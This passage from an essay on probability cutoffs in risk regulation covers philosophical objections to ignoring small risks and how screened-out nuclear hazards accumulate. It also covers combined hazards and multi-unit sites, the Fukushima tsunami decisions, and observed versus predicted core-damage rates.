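Grouping outcomes that are equally good or bad, so that the two kinds of asbestos count as one, does not solve the problem. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) gives a counterexample, a game in which a player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the largest prize is $2 million, the game is worth about $1 million on average. But every amount has a probability of less than one in 2 million, and no two are equally good, so a person with a one-in-a-million cutoff would ignore them all.

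Kosonen discusses a better version, which she calls tail discounting. The decision-maker ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end. Blue and brown asbestos then count together because both are at the bad end, and Pruss's game keeps nearly all its value. A regulator who followed this rule would compare the cutoff with the total chance of any outcome at least as bad as a given accident. Engineers usually compare it with the chance of one hazard at a time, so their results depend on how they divide up the hazards.

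### Ties, repeated choices and deliberate risks

Lundgren and Stefánsson object that ignoring a risk completely can make a worse option look equally good. They imagine a risk analyst who must rank two playground paints by their effects on health. The paints are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If the analyst counts that risk as zero, the paints rank equally. But the safer paint is never worse for anyone's health and might be better, so it should rank higher.

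The simplest reply is to use small probabilities to break ties. Comar's first rule has much the same effect, because the extra risk from the second paint brings no benefit and is easy to avoid. Tie-breaking resolves the playground example, but Kosonen shows that it still ranks options wrongly in more complicated cases. Tail discounting avoids those mistakes too.

Ignoring a small probability is also harder to justify when the choice is repeated. Someone who takes a one-in-2-million chance of death every day for 70 years, ignoring it each time, faces a total risk of about 1.3 percent. Yoaav Isaacs (2016) raised a problem about sequences of choices in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected*. Nicholas Smith and Monton replied that a person should evaluate relevantly similar choices together.

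That reply is sensible, but it creates a problem when the choices belong to different people. In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many countries could each try to stop it, each with a tiny chance of success. If each country ignores its own chance, none of them tries and the asteroid almost certainly hits. If they consider their chances together, they all try. But then whether a country should act depends on what choices other countries face, even countries it cannot influence.

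Evaluating choices together does not help with another of Kosonen's examples. Ticket A pays a fortune for guessing all seven lottery numbers, and ticket B pays a modest sum for guessing at least five. A woman who ignores the chance of guessing all seven thinks A is worthless and prefers B. But if she learns that five of her guesses are right, the chance that the other two are also right is no longer negligible, and she will swap B for A. Since she can foresee this, she will pay now to prevent the swap, even though she could keep B for free. She could avoid this loss by sticking to her original plan, but she would then have to refuse a swap that she thinks is good at the time. Kosonen uses the example against a related view, but it works equally well against a probability cutoff. The same reversal can occur at a nuclear plant, where the risk of an accident that requires two failures may seem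 negligible until the first one happens.

A low probability also seems a poor excuse for someone who creates a risk on purpose. Adler imagines a man who plays Russian roulette with another person's life, using a bomb that has a one-in-10-million chance of exploding. If it goes off, he has plainly wronged the victim. Martin Smith makes the same point with a lottery in which one ticket means death. He proposes ignoring an outcome only if it would be *abnormal*, meaning that something would have to go wrong for it to happen, such as a driver's brakes failing on the way to the pharmacy. Drawing the fatal ticket is as normal a result as drawing any other, so under his proposal nobody may ignore it.

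The proposal resembles the engineers' original use of "incredible", before analysts tied the word to a number. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) made three objections to it in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith answered them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Whatever its merits for a single driver, the proposal is of limited use to a regulator, because brake failure is abnormal on any one trip but bound to happen somewhere among millions of trips a day.

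### One in a million people, or 330 people

A risk at FDA's cutoff can cause hundreds of cancers if a whole country is exposed. If 330 million people each have a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from some chemical, about 330 of them will get cancer from it, or nearly five a year over 70 years. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 for the 1,000 people who live near a factory will cause 0.1 of a case on average. An agency that ignores the first risk and regulates the second ignores 3,300 times as many expected cases as it addresses.

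The figure of 330 assumes that everyone faces the full risk. The agency usually estimates the risk to a heavily exposed person, and most people's risk is lower. Travis (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, found that almost a third of the federal estimates of population risk he reviewed multiplied the highest individual risk by the number of people. He preferred the method that adds up people's different exposures.

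Joshua Menkes and R. Scott Frey, in Whipple's volume, calculated how far a cutoff would have to fall to keep the number of deaths constant as more people are exposed. If an agency accepts one death in 1,000 years from a hazard, it can allow a yearly risk of one in a million for each of 1,000 people. For each of 250 million people, it can allow only 4 in a trillion.

Lundgren and Stefánsson use this arithmetic to pose a dilemma. They argue first that the cutoff must depend on the number of people exposed. A risk of 1 in 10,000 might be negligible in a world of 100 people, since the chance of any death would be only 1 percent. Peterson thought nobody would doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible, but among 100 billion billion people it would kill about 100 million.

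The dilemma is about whom to count. Suppose 33,000 towns of 10,000 people each consider the same one-in-a-million risk. Each town has a 1 percent chance of a case and might reasonably ignore it, but about 330 people will fall ill nationwide. If officials apply the cutoff town by town, they ignore harm that is almost certain to occur. If they apply it to everyone, Lundgren and Stefánsson argue, they must also consider future generations and the other chemicals that people will introduce later. No regulator can do that, so the cutoff no longer saves any work.

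The first half of the dilemma is convincing, but the second sets too high a standard. An official can multiply a chemical's risk by the number of people likely to use it without predicting every future chemical. A full cost-benefit analysis would also have to leave out most of the distant future, so this difficulty is not a reason to reject cutoffs in particular. Aven and Seif have similarly defended the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren dispute this in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). A regulator could also ignore a risk only when the evidence for the estimate is strong. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already replied that the same dilemma arises wherever the evidence is strong enough for the cutoff to apply.

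### Adler's case against regulating by individual risk

Adler goes further and finds no support in the major moral theories for a cutoff on individual risk, at least for a decision-maker who can reason without limit. For someone who wants to maximize welfare, the value of a policy is:

p × (value if the harm occurs) + (1 − p) × (value if it does not)

As the probability of a harm gets smaller, the harm counts for less, but there is no cutoff below which it stops counting. The same is true for someone who cares only about health. It is also true for an official who judges a particular policy by imagining a contract among self-interested people, if each of them maximizes expected benefit. If these people instead prepare for the worst case, they must consider every possible outcome, however unlikely. Adler leaves open whether a contract about general rules, rather than a single policy, might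 include a cutoff.

Theories of rights look more promising, since a tiny risk plausibly wrongs no one. Adler replies with the example of a polluting process that kills ten more people a year than a cleaner one but saves $70 million. If each death counts as a loss of $6 million, the benefit is only slightly larger than the harm of $60 million, and anyone who takes rights seriously will demand a much wider margin. If both the deaths and the savings are divided by 100, the highest individual risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, but the benefit is still only slightly larger than the harm, so the process is still wrong. If only the deaths are divided by 100, the process may well be permissible, because what matters is the size of the risk compared with the benefit.

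Regulators still have a good reason to look at individual risk. An agency that considered only total deaths might let a factory impose a 1 in 100 chance of death on each of ten neighbours, since that comes to only 0.1 expected deaths. A limit on individual risk would protect them. This argument supports capping the risk to any one person, as HSE's upper line does, but not ignoring every risk below a minimum.

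### Ten deaths or everyone

A limit on individual risk also cannot distinguish many separate deaths from one catastrophe. If each of 8 billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from some cause this year, that could mean about 8,000 separate deaths or a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies at once.

Societal limits can distinguish between them by setting a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. They can take the same form as Farmer's line for reactor accidents, with deaths in place of radioactive iodine. If the exponent a is 1, the average number of deaths a year at the limit is the same for accidents of every size. If a is greater than 1, large accidents must be rarer still. One argument for this is that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy whole communities, so its harm grows faster than the number of deaths. The main argument against it is that regulators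 will spend more to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one, when the same money could have saved more people. For most accidents, these arguments are closely balanced. But if everyone dies, nobody is left to recover and there are no later generations, which is a strong reason to count the loss as worse than 8 billion separate deaths.

The table starts from a cutoff of one in a million a year for an accident that kills ten people. The second column gives the average number of deaths if larger accidents have the same cutoff. The last two columns give the cutoffs that a societal limit would require instead.

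| Deaths in one accident | Average deaths a year at a fixed cutoff | Yearly cutoff if a = 1 | Yearly cutoff if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 32 trillion |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 1 in 800 trillion | 1 in 23 quintillion |

An analyst using a fixed cutoff applies the same frequency threshold to an accident that would kill ten people and one that would kill everyone, although at equal frequencies the second causes 800 million times as many deaths on average. Barrington (2022) makes the general point in *Deontological decision theory* that people who exclude a possibility become indifferent to how bad it would be. They also become indifferent to its exact probability, so they have no reason to make an excluded catastrophe less likely.

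A fixed cutoff is easier to defend when the accidents it covers are all roughly the same size. An aircraft that hits a waste store can release only what the store contains, so DOE could reasonably set one number for stores with similar contents. That defence does not work for a hazard that might kill ten people or everyone. A proportional societal limit would let an analyst ignore human extinction only below 1 in 800 trillion a year. Nobody could show from experience that an event is that rare, since the universe is less than 14 billion years old.

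## What happens when many screened-out hazards are added together?

Analysts usually compare hazards with a cutoff one at a time, so the cutoff limits how much each omitted hazard can add to a plant's risk, but not their total. If an analyst omits n hazards, each with a frequency just below a cutoff c, their combined frequency is almost n × c. Twenty hazards just under one in a million a year would add nearly 20 in a million a year to a reactor's core damage frequency, or nearly a fifth of a total allowance of one in 10,000 a year.

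The total grows with the number of reactors and the years they run. Suppose analysts drop 20 such hazards at each of 400 reactors, close to the number operating worldwide, and the reactors run for 40 years:

20 hazards × 1/1,000,000 a year × 400 reactors × 40 years = 0.32 accidents

IAEA's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), a technical report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the usual formula for turning this average into a probability. It assumes that accidents happen at random and independently:

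chance of at least one accident = 1 − e^(−expected number)

Since the expected number of accidents that analysts left out is 0.32, there is about a 27 percent chance that at least one reactor has such an accident.

That figure illustrates the upper end, because most omitted hazards lie far below the cutoff. The Belgian estimate for meteorites, for instance, was less than one in a billion. If 18 of the 20 hazards have a frequency of one in 100 million and the other two are just under one in a million, the chance falls to about 3 percent. Those two hazards then make up more than 90 percent of the omitted risk, so a regulator who worries about accumulation should start with the hazards just below the cutoff.

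### When one cause affects many reactors

An earthquake can damage every reactor on a site, and a solar storm can cut off power to several plants at once. Shared causes like these leave the expected number of damaged reactors at 0.32 but make it more likely that several are damaged together.

| How the omitted hazards strike | Expected number of damaged reactors | Chance of at least one accident | Reactors damaged each time |
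|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor at a time | 0.32 | 27% | 1 |
| All four reactors on a site together | 0.32 | 8% | 4 |
| All 400 reactors together | 0.32 | 0.08% | 400 |

Accidents become less frequent but larger. The last row describes by far the worst disaster, but it would look the safest to someone who considered only the chance of at least one accident.

Analysts can also share a mistake. Suppose they all use a method that has a 10 percent chance of being badly wrong. If it is wrong, each omitted hazard occurs ten times in a million years, and if it is right, none ever occurs. The mean for each hazard is still one in a million per year, and the IAEA notes that means add up correctly even when the estimates depend on one another. The chance of any accident is then only about 10 percent, but if the method is wrong, the 400 reactors will have about three accidents.

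### A lower cutoff for safer plants

US nuclear regulators limit the share of a plant's risk that analysts can omit by lowering the cutoff for safer plants. *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026), a paper by five engineers at the reactor designer Westinghouse, gives the reasoning. A US plant may use risk estimates to justify voluntary changes if its total core damage frequency is no more than about one in 10,000 a year. The traditional cutoff of one in a million is 1 percent of that limit. But under NRC guidance, analysts should adjust the cutoff to the plant's own baseline, meaning its risk from accidents that begin with a fault inside the plant. For a new design with a baseline of about one in a million a year, a cutoff of 1 percent would be one in 100 million.

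Fiely and colleagues object that this requires more work at safer plants. A solar storm is no more frequent at a new plant than at an old one, but analysts at the old plant can drop it after a simple check, while those at the new plant may need a detailed study.

Their own calculation for solar storms shows the difficulty. A storm stronger than the one of March 1989 reaches the Earth about once every 51 years. They assume it would cut off outside power permanently, after which a new plant would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. This gives a core damage frequency of about 2 in 100 million per year.

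An even larger storm could also disable the plant's control electronics. Sunspot records show no sign of one in 400 years. The engineers use a standard statistical rule that treats zero observed events as half an event, which gives a frequency of 0.5 ÷ 400, or once in 800 years. They again assume a one-in-a-million chance that such a storm leads to core damage, so these storms add about 0.1 in 100 million a year. The total of about 2.1 in 100 million is about twice the new cutoff but a fiftieth of the old one.

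The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of core damage. If losing the control electronics raised that chance to one in 100,000, the larger storms alone would exceed the new cutoff. Fiely and colleagues say a better estimate would probably have to come from the physics of such storms, because there are too few events for a statistical estimate.

A hazard with the same core damage frequency is no more dangerous to the public at a new plant than at an old one, but the lower cutoff keeps the estimate of total risk meaningful. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor has an estimated core damage frequency of 2.2 in a million a year, made up of 0.4 from internal faults, 0.2 from floods, 0.7 from fires and an allowance of 0.9 for earthquakes. Under the old cutoff, two omitted hazards could nearly double that figure, and a buyer or regulator could not tell how much safer the new design was.

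### Seventeen sizes of meteorite

As with the blue and brown asbestos, dividing a hazard into parts can change the result. Fiely and colleagues sort meteorites into 17 size classes. For each class, they estimate how often one hits the Earth and how far away its blast would produce 100-mile-per-hour winds, which they assume would destroy a plant. As in the Belgian calculation, they then multiply the frequency by the share of the Earth's surface within that distance of the plant. The table shows the five classes that contribute most.

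| Diameter | Strikes on Earth per million years | Radius of damage | Damaging strikes at one plant per 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,500 metres | 0.7 | 1,350 km | 0.79 |
| 100 to 200 metres | 334 | 50 km | 0.51 |
| 50 to 75 metres | 1,300 | 22 km | 0.39 |
| 25 to 50 metres | 8,730 | 24 km | 3.1 |
| 3 to 10 metres | 1,500,000 | 1 km | 0.93 |
| Other 12 classes together | | | 0.87 |
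| All 17 classes | | | Over 6 |

Sixteen of the 17 classes fall below the cutoff of one in 100 million a year. An analyst who screened each class separately would drop all 16, although together they come to 3.5 in 100 million. Splitting the remaining class, 25 to 50 metres, into four classes of equal frequency would put each of those below the cutoff too. The analyst would then have screened out the whole hazard, even though meteorites would be just as likely as before. IAEA's *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), a guide to building reactor risk models, allows analysts to screen subclasses but tells them to check that the division does not remove the whole hazard or seriously understate its risk. Fiely and colleagues add the classes together and conclude that they cannot drop meteorites without more analysis.

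The Westinghouse total is nearly 80 times the Belgian estimate. The Belgian engineers counted only meteorites at least 100 metres across, whereas about 70 percent of the Westinghouse total comes from smaller ones. The Westinghouse figure is probably too high for most sizes, since new plants can likely withstand winds above 100 miles per hour. It may be much too low for the largest class, objects more than 1.5 kilometres across. Such an object could cause a global catastrophe, and if it disabled plants everywhere, the frequency at each plant would be 70 in 100 million.

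### What Westinghouse's engineers propose

One proposal is to set the cutoff at 1 percent of a plant's total risk, counting fires, floods and earthquakes as well as internal faults. For the AP1000, that would be about 2 in 100 million a year. This is a sensible correction, because the present baseline leaves out most of the plant's estimated risk. But it would not settle either of the engineers' main examples, because meteorites would still be well above the cutoff and solar storms would be almost exactly on it.

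Fiely and colleagues also suggest that analysts stop refining their estimates for hazards that would destroy a plant whatever its design. They argue that such work cannot improve the design, and that the hazard would probably harm the neighbours more than the reactor would. Their argument is less convincing for a hazard with local effects. A 40-metre meteorite might devastate everything within 24 kilometres, but the wind could carry radioactive material to people beyond that distance.

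The argument is stronger for their last proposal, to leave out events that would devastate a continent or the whole world, even if their frequency exceeds the cutoff. Like the Nuclear Energy Agency, they would drop the largest meteorites, in their case those over 1.5 kilometres across. The smaller meteorites would still contribute more than five in 100 million a year. For plants within 60 miles of Yellowstone, they apply similar reasoning to a super-eruption there, which has an estimated chance of one in 730,000 a year. Plants up to 500 miles away would still need further analysis.

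### Keeping omitted hazards in the total

A simpler way to handle accumulation is to stop studying a hazard but keep a rough estimate of its risk in the total. The IAEA recommends this for hazards that start inside a plant, such as fires and burst pipes. Analysts may use a simplified upper estimate for each minor hazard, but they should include the sum of these estimates in the final result. The agency also asks for a cumulative check where designers claim to have "practically eliminated" certain accidents, meaning that the accidents are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

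NRC guidance takes the same approach to fire. Analysts divide a plant into areas and may drop an area from detailed study because its estimated fire risk is small. They must still add that estimate to the plant's total. If they drop an area on qualitative grounds, they have no estimate to add, but they must still consider whether a fire could spread from that area to others.

Adding rough upper estimates for screened-out hazards can distort the total. If analysts added 20 hazards at one in a million each to the AP1000's 2.2 in a million, about 90 percent of the new total would come from deliberately pessimistic figures. IAEA warns that such figures can make the more realistic ones look unimportant, which could lead managers to spend money on the wrong repairs. Listing the omitted hazards on a separate line would show how large they might be without hiding the rest.

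Analysts must also avoid counting the same accident twice. A model of internal faults often includes power cuts due to bad weather, and a model of storms may include them again. To add the risks from high winds and heavy rain correctly, analysts need separate frequencies for wind without rain, rain without wind, and both together.

### Two hazards at once

Adding frequencies is not enough when one hazard makes another more dangerous. Taekema and Brinkman (2019), in *Assessing Combinations of Hazards in a Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, give the example of a shipping container falling on a structure. If the structure can bear the impact, an analyst may screen out the hazard as within the design basis. But the structure might not bear the combined load of the impact and an extreme wind.

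They therefore recommend reconsidering a hazard that analysts dropped because the plant could withstand it or because it rarely led to core damage. Analysts need not reconsider a hazard they dropped because it was too rare, since two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens.

For two independent hazards, the second matters only if it arrives before staff have repaired the damage from the first:

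frequency of A × frequency of B × repair time in years

If two independent hazards each occur once in 1,000 years and repairs take a week, the combination occurs about 1.9 times in 100 million years. But the hazards may be linked, as when an earthquake starts a fire. If the first leads to the second one time in ten, the combination occurs once in 10,000 years, which is about 5,000 times as often. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence could screen out a combination that the plant should be built to withstand.

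Taekema and Brinkman tested their method on the High Flux Reactor at Petten, in the Netherlands. Six hazards remained after the original screening, and the pair added back extreme rain and extreme snow, which analysts had dropped because the plant was designed for them. The eight hazards gave 64 ordered pairs, including each hazard followed by itself. With a cutoff of one in a billion a year and cautious assumptions, nine of the independent pairs needed closer study, but the team eventually screened out all 64.

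This creates the same accumulation problem, since 64 pairs just under the cutoff would add up to 6.4 in 100 million a year. The actual omitted total is probably much smaller. The team dropped most pairs because an existing analysis covered them or because the second hazard did not make the outcome worse.

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency is trying to standardize this work. Choi, Itoi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards*, describe four stages:

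1. Use experience and engineering judgment to remove combinations that clearly do not matter.
2. Estimate how often each remaining combination would occur, and assume for this purpose that it would always damage the core.
3. Examine what it would do to buildings and equipment, including any that the first hazard had already weakened.
4. Examine how the whole plant and its staff would respond, including delays to repairs.

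Before combining hazards, analysts screen each one separately, using much the same criteria as the Belgian engineers. But Choi and colleagues keep some hazards that matter only in combination. For example, a chemical spill from a road accident may pose little danger to the plant by itself, but after another hazard it could hinder operators or block access to the site.

They retained 25 hazards and sorted them into 16 groups, which reduces the number of possible pairs from 300 to 120. They have drafted a table of combinations for Japanese plants but have so far described the last three stages only in outline.

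### Several reactors on one site

Most risk models cover one reactor, although many sites have several. Stutzke (2014), in *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Accident Risk*, derives an upper limit for a site with n identical reactors:

site risk ≤ n × (risk per reactor from shared events) + n² × (risk per reactor from single-reactor events)

Shared events, such as earthquakes, affect all the reactors at once. Single-reactor events, such as a burst pipe, begin at one reactor but may spread. The factor for single-reactor events is n² because such an event can begin at any of the n reactors and, at worst, damage all n. On a site with six reactors, the factor is 6 for shared events and 36 for single-reactor events.

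Stutzke, who worked at the NRC, applied the formula to older estimates for two American sites with two reactors each. The figures are a nearby resident's chance of early death from an accident, in millionths per year.

| Site | Earthquakes, per reactor | Internal faults and fires, per reactor | Upper limit for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | 1.6 | 0.0005 | 3.2 |
| Surry, Virginia | 0.18 | 0.017 | 0.43 |

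At both sites the limit is about double the risk from one reactor, mainly because earthquakes dominate the risk. The limit is probably somewhat too high, because the formula assumes that two damaged reactors do twice as much harm as one, while informal NRC calculations suggest that the health effects less than double.

The assumption of identical, separate reactors can also make the estimate too low. Suppose two reactors share a spare diesel generator that can serve only one at a time. If each reactor's risk is calculated as though the spare were available to it, adding the two results counts the spare twice. Reactors at separate sites can also share a hazard. The Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey count as separate sites but stand side by side, so one earthquake could damage all three of their reactors.

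Spent fuel pools add further combinations. The IAEA explains that two reactors and one pool can fail in seven combinations: any one alone (three), any two together (three), or all three together (one). A site with n reactors and pools in total has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so six reactors with six pools would have 4,095. Analysts also define damage differently for a reactor core and a fuel pool, so it can make more sense to add up the releases of radioactive material, or their effects on people, than the frequencies of damage.

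### Pesticides that act on the same enzyme

Chemical regulators sometimes assess small exposures as a group. The Food Quality Protection Act, for example, requires EPA to consider the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body by the same mechanism. One such group is the organophosphates, insecticides that block an enzyme that nerves need to work properly. EPA converts a person's dose of each one into an equivalent dose of a reference pesticide, then adds up the results:

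combined dose = Σ (dose of each pesticide × its potency relative to the reference)

If a pesticide is half as potent as the reference pesticide, 2 micrograms of it count as 1 microgram of the reference. Suppose a child takes in ten organophosphates, each at one-fifth of its own safe dose. A regulator who checked them separately would pass all ten, but the combined dose is twice the safe level.

If the risk from a carcinogen is proportional to dose, ten one-in-a-million risks add up to about ten in a million. The combined effect of ten organophosphates can be worse. Toxicologists generally assume that these chemicals do no harm to nerves below some dose, but ten doses that would each be harmless alone can together exceed it, much as a falling container and an extreme wind can together break a structure that would survive either one.

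As with meteorites, the result depends on how analysts group the hazards. EPA groups organophosphates because they act on the same enzyme, so the combined dose leaves out chemicals that damage nerves in other ways.

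## Have severe nuclear accidents been as rare as the assessments said?

Only experience can show whether analysts' total estimates of accident frequency are roughly right. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to test at least the higher predicted frequencies. The most recent severe accident, at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, came from a hazard that the plant's owner had studied for years.

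### The wave at Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed the plant for a sea level of 3.122 metres. TEPCO's own timeline, *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, traces this figure to a tsunami from Chile. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method, which started from the largest past earthquakes and varied details such as their position and angle. The method gave TEPCO a height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, so the company raised pumps and made buildings watertight.

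That July, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term evaluation of the Japan Trench, the deep fault zone offshore. It concluded that a tsunami-producing earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. The engineers' method included no such earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO kept its design height while the society worked on a probabilistic method that could take the evaluation into account. In 2006 the company published a trial calculation using that method, which it regarded as still under development.

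New government guidelines in September 2006 required operators to recheck their plants, even against very unlikely tsunamis. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* describes what followed, largely from testimony in later court cases. TEPCO's tsunami engineers decided around December 2007 to adopt the government's evaluation. In spring 2008 a contractor calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at a site only 10 metres above the sea, and the engineers began to study a sea wall and a breakwater.

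On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second-in-command of the nuclear division, decided to keep the old design height for the time being and ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the evaluation. Makoto Takao, a manager in the tsunami group, testified that he "lost heart". In 2009 the group proposed a team from several departments to plan countermeasures. Another manager objected that manufacturers could hardly work on the problem without a set water level, and Muto's decision prevented the group from setting one. That February, TEPCO updated its official estimate with new seabed and tide data, but the result was only 5.4 to 6.1 metres.

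Geologists had meanwhile found evidence of a great ninth-century tsunami, known as Jogan. TEPCO made preliminary calculations and searched the coast for sediment the tsunami had left, but found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) reports that on 7 March 2011 the company showed the regulator studies suggesting a wave of up to 10 metres and promised a new assessment by October. A tsunami about 14 metres high arrived four days later.

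Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators (Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). If each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years.

### Why the plant was not ready

There is little sign that TEPCO screened out the wave with a probability cutoff. TEPCO took its design height from the 2002 method, which did not assign a frequency to the wave. But a cutoff might well have led to the same decision. In *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017) estimated how often a tsunami as large as the 2011 one would pass a point off the Fukushima coast. They used two sets of earthquake models and calculated the frequency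 as of 10 March 2011, the day before the disaster.

The older models limited earthquakes to about the largest size on record and put the frequency of a tsunami like the one in 2011 below one in a million a year. An analyst using those models and a one-in-a-million cutoff could have left that tsunami out of the analysis. The newer models allowed several sections of the fault to break together in a larger earthquake, and put the frequency at about one in 1,000 a year. One assumption about the largest possible earthquake could therefore change the estimate a thousandfold. Sugino and his colleagues worked with hindsight, so their newer figure does not show what a careful analyst would have found in 2010.

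According to TEPCO's timeline, no tsunami had originated in the sea off Fukushima, so there was no model of a wave source there. The lack of a precedent helps explain much of the earlier history, including the low estimate of 2002. It cannot explain the decisions of 2008 and 2009, because by then TEPCO had calculated that an earthquake there, even one much smaller than the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011, could send water 5.7 metres above the level of the site.

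The evidence suggests that managers did not act on a warning during those last three years. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second-in-command of the department that oversaw the tsunami group, told prosecutors he had thought it unrealistic to prepare for a 15.7-metre wave. He admitted there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. Okuyama also quotes the inquiry by Japan's parliament, which found a "distortion of risk management" at TEPCO. On 3 March 2011 the company was still asking officials to reword a new government evaluation so that it would not imply repeated Jogan-type earthquakes.

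TEPCO maintains that its precautions were appropriate given the knowledge of the time. Its spokeswoman told Kageyama that none of the findings were conclusive and that the government had not ordered immediate action. According to research cited in the company's briefing paper, a reassessment would take two or three more years, although the researcher himself said the danger was already evident. Uncertainty about the wave's height was a fair reason to hesitate over the size of a sea wall, but a weaker reason to put off smaller measures, such as placing some backup power on higher ground. A wall begun in 2008 might not have been ready in time, or might not have held.

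### What counts as an accident?

One accident cannot show whether severe accidents have been more common than predicted. In April 2011 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told U.S. senators that core melts had been far more frequent worldwide than the NRC considered safe (*Senate Hearing 112-909*). Fuller Treacy Money's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns*, a reposted press article, gives the rate as one core-damage accident per 1,309 reactor-years, against an NRC goal of no more than one per 10,000. His count included early reactors such as Fermi 1, near Detroit, and some types no longer in commercial use.

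Raju started from a list by Cochran and a colleague but kept only commercial reactors where a significant amount of fuel had melted. His eight cases are two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* uses a wider definition that includes any core damage.

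*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counted only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. It used 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, and the table uses 15,000.

| Count | Fukushima counted as | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | Not stated | About 11 | 14,400 | 1,309 reactor-years |
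| Visualizing Energy | One | 10 | Over 19,000 | 1,900 |
| Raju | Three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 |
| Raju | One | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 |
| Sornette and colleagues | Three | 5 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Sornette and colleagues | One | 3 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The highest rate is almost four times the lowest, mostly because of what each count includes. Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, so a comparison with it should count Fukushima as three damaged cores. An estimate of how often an accident will happen somewhere should count it as one event.

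*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 events that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage. They occurred at nuclear facilities of all kinds, including mines and fuel plants. Events costing at least $20 million occurred at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per operating reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. This is five to eight times Raju's rate for core damage, but most of these events were not meltdowns, so the two rates do not conflict.

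Their main finding concerns the size of the losses:

share of these events costing at least x = ($20 million ÷ x)^0.55

By this formula, about one event in 45 would cost $20 billion or more. With an exponent below 1, the largest disaster usually accounts for much of the total cost, and Fukushima made up nearly 60 percent of the damage in the data. Wheatley and his colleagues estimated a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. They lengthened this period to between 60 and 150 years in a later analysis of 216 events, according to its abstract, which the Rising Powers Initiative reproduces.

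### What had the assessments predicted?

According to Sornette and colleagues, risk assessments for most existing reactors of the common water-cooled type put the frequency of core damage between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 a year per reactor. At the higher frequency, 15,000 reactor-years should have produced about 1.5 damaged cores, but the researchers counted five. They called the discrepancy worrying but warned against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers.

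Raju compared the record with the much lower figures that manufacturers gave for newer designs: about 7 in 10 million a year for the French EPR, 5 in 10 million for Westinghouse's AP1000, and 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India. He assumed that every reactor had the same constant accident rate and that every possible rate was equally likely before seeing the record. Even when he counted Fukushima as one accident, he found only about 3 chances in a billion billion that the true rate was as low as the EPR's figure.

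That is overwhelming evidence that the reactors in the record did not have the accident rate claimed for the EPR, but none of them was an EPR and nobody had claimed that rate for them. Raju anticipated this objection and repeated the calculation with safety improving steadily over time. The probability rose to only about one in 100 billion. But he allowed for at most a 50-fold improvement, while the EPR's claimed rate is more than 500 times lower than the average rate he observed. His assumption therefore largely excluded the manufacturer's claim.

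Downer and Ramana, citing Raju, Cochran and Wheatley, state that catastrophic accidents have been more frequent than official assessments predicted "by orders-of-magnitude". This is true of the one-in-a-million predictions, but the observed rates in the table are only two to eight times a prediction of one in 10,000.

Another defense of the assessments is that the accidents happened at other kinds of reactors. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, observes that after an accident abroad, engineers commonly say they do not build or operate their reactors that way. The argument has some force, since three of Raju's six events involved graphite reactors, which are now a small part of the world's fleet. It is less persuasive for Fukushima, whose reactors had an American design still in use in the United States.

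Analysts also make each prediction for a particular plant. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) describes core damage frequency as a figure for one reactor, calculated partly from that reactor's own operating history. A worldwide average cannot refute the estimate for one unusually safe plant. But if most plants' estimates were right, their average should roughly match the worldwide rate of core damage, so a large mismatch would still count against the assessments as a group.

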